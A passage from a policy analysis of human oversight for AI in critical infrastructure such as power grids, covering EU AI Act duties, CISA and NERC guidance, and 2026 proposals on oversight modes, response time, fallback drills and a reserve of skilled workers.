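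The Act does not specify how much time a supervisor must have to respond. The same minimum would make little sense for a traffic plan and a voltage controller, but without any requirement a company could appoint a qualified supervisor for a system that fails in two seconds. The word "effectively" in the Act may give regulators grounds to object to such an arrangement. Technical standards could go further and require the company to show that its supervisor has enough time to act, as nuclear designers already must.

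The provision on automation bias is also of limited use, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not reliably prevent it. The requirement for a safe stop is more useful, but it is hard to meet on a power grid, where stopping a controller may leave an imbalance uncorrected.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026. Until then, there will be little evidence of how regulators interpret effective oversight.

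### Guidance and grid standards in the United States

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The agencies advise operators to keep a person involved in important decisions, to monitor the AI, and to have a way to run the equipment without it. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions or letting staff lose their manual skills.

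The guidance is voluntary and sets no general response time. Its advice on fallback is more specific than a requirement that a human be present, because an operator can test it. A water company could switch off its AI during a drill and measure how long staff take to restore manual control. If they take ten minutes and a tank overflows after six minutes, the company needs a larger tank, an automatic valve or a faster procedure.

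NERC's standards mainly set out the utility's duties, whatever tools it uses. They require certified operators to be present in control rooms and set deadlines for correcting the most dangerous violations. NERC warns that modern relays can switch circuits within milliseconds, and that adding more such devices creates more rules and interdependencies. It asks for careful maintenance, upgrades and a better understanding of how the parts interact, but does not propose that people approve each action.

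NERC also relies on reviewing incidents after they happen. Its 2026 recommendations include continuing to publish incident analyses and sharing the lessons with the industry, according to the American Public Power Association. Utilities can use such reviews to correct a setting before the next disturbance, if they recorded what their equipment did.

### Proposals from 2026

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four kinds of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure:

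| Mode | What people do | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set safety limits beforehand | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping electrical cascades |
| Human on the loop | Supervise and interrupt | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve before action | Restoring service, other high-consequence decisions |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and escalation rules | Crises and disaster recovery |

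Much of this fits the evidence on fast cascades and premature reconnections. Sharma and Pursiainen also expect systems to combine these modes or switch between them, so one grid could use all four.

Sharma and Pursiainen's criteria can conflict. Shedding load in Ohio in 2003 would have been a high-consequence decision, which favours human approval, but also a time-critical one, which favours automation. They list response time as a factor, but the only figure they give is milliseconds, for full automation. They set no minimum time for the modes that involve people, so their proposal does not settle the cases in between.

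Sharma and Pursiainen's fourth mode gives people more responsibility during a crisis, although they acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement. They recommend simulator training and exercises. People in command can also make many decisions beforehand, such as which hospitals must keep their power. Handing over control only once a crisis has begun uses up some of the time available to respond.

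Other proposals focus more on the qualities of the AI or the reviewer than on how fast either must respond. Knuckey draws four requirements for reliable AI from conversations with technology companies: it should give the same answer to the same question, rely on structured knowledge, indicate when it does not have an answer, and let operators trace its reasoning. The last two would help a reviewer who has time to read the explanation. The first does not guarantee accuracy, since the AI may give the same wrong answer every time.

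CSIS recommends human oversight of critical decisions mainly for accountability, along with realistic test environments and backup systems in case the AI fails. Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person even when that person could not have intervened, but naming someone does not necessarily enable a utility to stop a cascade.

In a December 2026 Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that reversing course is impractical or too expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related economic argument, based on Perrow's theory, that companies and countries that prepare for recurring AI accidents could do better than those that merely develop AI first.

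Oversight also has to work in an emergency. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* argues that principles such as those in the EU AI Act assume that institutions have continuous capacity and reliable infrastructure, which are often the first things to weaken under stress. Waymo's assistants in San Francisco, who were overloaded during the blackout, are an example. A company with enough reviewers for an ordinary day would have passed a test that only checked whether human reviewers were present, but it would still have failed in the blackout.

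RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes a trained reserve to keep skilled people available for essential work, including grid operations. Governments would fund training places and pay experienced workers to stay, and reserve members would renew their certificates and take part in drills. RAND cites the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American states had to call back retired programmers to maintain old unemployment-benefit systems.

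A reserve of human operators could help a utility run its grid by hand for days after a cyberattack disabled its AI. The utility would still need automatic safeguards to keep the grid stable for the first minutes, until the operators reached the control room. Drills could measure how long they take to arrive and test whether they can still operate a grid that AI has been running since they last worked on it.
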